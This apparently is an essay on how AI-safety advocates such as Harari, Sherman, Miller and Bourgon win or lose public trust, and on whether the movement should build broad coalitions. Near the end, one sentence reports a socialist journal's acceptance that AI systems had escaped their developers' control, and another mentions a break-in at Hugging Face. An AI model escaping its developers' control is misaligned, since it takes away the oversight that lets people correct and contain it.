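The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari reaches a different audience, the millions who read his book *Sapiens* and expect him to explain large changes simply. In Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview with a group that campaigns for less harmful technology, he said that AI might be the best technology people have ever created, but that his main worry was its speed. He argued that people adapt well but slowly, and that AI changes much faster than they can. He added that most of the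 people leading AI development agree, after an hour or two of discussion, that slowing down would be a good idea.

A listener can accept this argument without believing that machines could have goals, which makes it easy to follow. But it is an argument for more time, and it leaves out what might go wrong at the end.

Harari also uses the printing press as a warning. The press spread the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for hunting witches, and so helped to cause tens of thousands of deaths. *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, in the company newsletter of Electe, praises the example but objects that the press decided nothing, since people sold the pamphlets and officials printed forms with blank spaces for the names of the accused. One newsletter can't show how Harari's readers reacted, but the objection is a good one. To answer it, he would need to explain why a system that can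 act towards a goal is different from a press. Historians are persuasive when they argue from history, but a well-read sceptic will challenge their analogies first.

### How speakers lose trust

John Sherman lost his post at the Center for AI Safety within weeks because of his remark about burning down laboratories. The organisation said the "connotation" of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman had come to the subject through a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in Time, and he now runs a non-profit called GuardRail Now. Transformer notes that he still describes AI in intense, hyperbolic terms. The qualities that make a speaker sound like an ordinary person rather than a researcher can also lead them to say things an organisation has to disown.

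Miller took a similar risk by asking for a shutdown "with extreme prejudice", a phrase best known as a euphemism for killing. He was talking about AI development, not people, but a hostile editor could use a few seconds of the recording to suggest otherwise.

A campaign can also suffer for what its followers do. The man arrested over the petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026 had reportedly posted 34 messages previously in the public chat of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that decades of climate activism, which also described a threat to civilisation, didn't produce the violence one might expect, and that organised politics may give angry people an alternative to violence. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because few climate activists warned that everyone might die within five years.

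Factual errors also do damage, though less visibly. Miller told the conference that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think doom is. A reader who was glad he had given the talk, but somewhat sceptical of the risk, objected that many people who build AI know a lot about it and aren't alarmed. Miller then said he should have specified knowledge of AI risks and safety, but the conference had heard only the original claim.

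When Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, spoke to Canadian members of parliament, he was asked about people who had feared earlier technologies. He agreed that many of them had been wrong, according to openparliament.ca. He named nuclear weapons as an exception, then explained why he thought AI that could automate thinking in general was different from machines that automate one task. Members who disagreed with him could see that he knew the strongest reason to doubt him.

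A speaker may also lose trust by seeming to join the campaign. In a discussion of Louwrentius's post on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter, who had disliked Bregman's work for nearly ten years, said that Bregman "skirts close to" effective altruism. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* introduced Transformer as an "effective altruist AI newsletter" before answering its article. Each remark gives readers a reason to stop treating the speaker as independent, though neither addresses whether the claims are true. Bregman made this easier by asking viewers to donate to AI safety organisations, which put him in a different position from a historian who only reports what he has found, even if nobody pays him.

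Marc Andreessen has accused AI safety campaigns of being paid propaganda, and a speaker can attract that accusation without having made any mistake. Open accounts help with listeners who are willing to check them. With other listeners, the speaker's best hope is that they will judge the claim separately from the person. The journalist Hamilton Nolan did so publicly in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*. Anthropic had used his book to train its models without permission, and he wrote that this might make him angry with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but had no bearing on what people should reasonably fear. A speaker who has a grievance against the industry but takes its warnings seriously may be more convincing to an anti-corporate audience than someone with no connection to the industry.

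### Should the movement grow?

People who worry about existential risk disagree about whether to seek a mass following. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the campaign group Humans First, argues that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape them. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money, so he thinks they need allies who have votes. He would begin with the people AI already affects, because he expects them to fight hardest. He sees job losses, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of an underlying problem, which is a small group of unaccountable investors and executives.

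Sherman agrees. He imagines a family in Ohio where the father has new AI rules at work, a company is building a data centre behind the school, the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT and the eldest wants to leave college for a construction job. He thinks campaigners should actively take up all of these worries, even though his own main concern is extinction. He says most people already think superintelligence is bad and need persuading that they can do something about it.

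The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement about everything would lose sight of catastrophic risk, the one subject that only safety advocates are likely to raise, because it would be the easiest part to drop when bargaining over a bill. He also thinks that popular measures, such as a ban on new data centres, are not always good policy. If experts backed weak measures to please their allies, they would damage their own credibility and the broad but vague public support that already exists for regulation. Leicht admits that keeping the discussion among insiders has drawbacks too. He sees a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

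Left-wing coverage in autumn 2026 gives each side some support. Links, a socialist journal, accepted that AI systems had escaped their developers' control, but called this "just the tip of the iceberg". It said the graver danger was capitalist companies using AI to shape what billions of people think. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, an interview with the historian Jill Lepore, Hedges opens by retelling the extinction warning and the Hugging Face break-in, but the introduction likewise says that the greatest risk is the people behind the technology. Both pieces brought the warning to a new audience but treated it as less important than another danger, much as Leicht feared. But Ansari asked for a ban on superintelligence by name, which is hard to explain if everyday concerns always push out the larger one.

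The allies disagree most clearly about data centres. McCoy and Sherman see opponents of data centres as natural partners, and Kane thinks their protests could gain useful time. But Bregman wants Europe to build data centres faster and calls for an end to local opposition. A campaign that recruited both him and the protesters would have to take a side or leave the disagreement unaddressed.

People who join a coalition must also decide what to do when an ally makes a bad argument for a good conclusion. *Conflicted on AI Politics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this problem first-hand. Its author worries about both engineered pandemics and unemployment, and often agrees with what other critics of AI want but thinks their reasons are wrong. Correcting these critics could alienate them, but staying silent would let errors spread under the movement's name, and a sceptic who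 found one would have grounds to doubt the rest. The author decided to keep objecting, but to put more effort into saying where they agreed.
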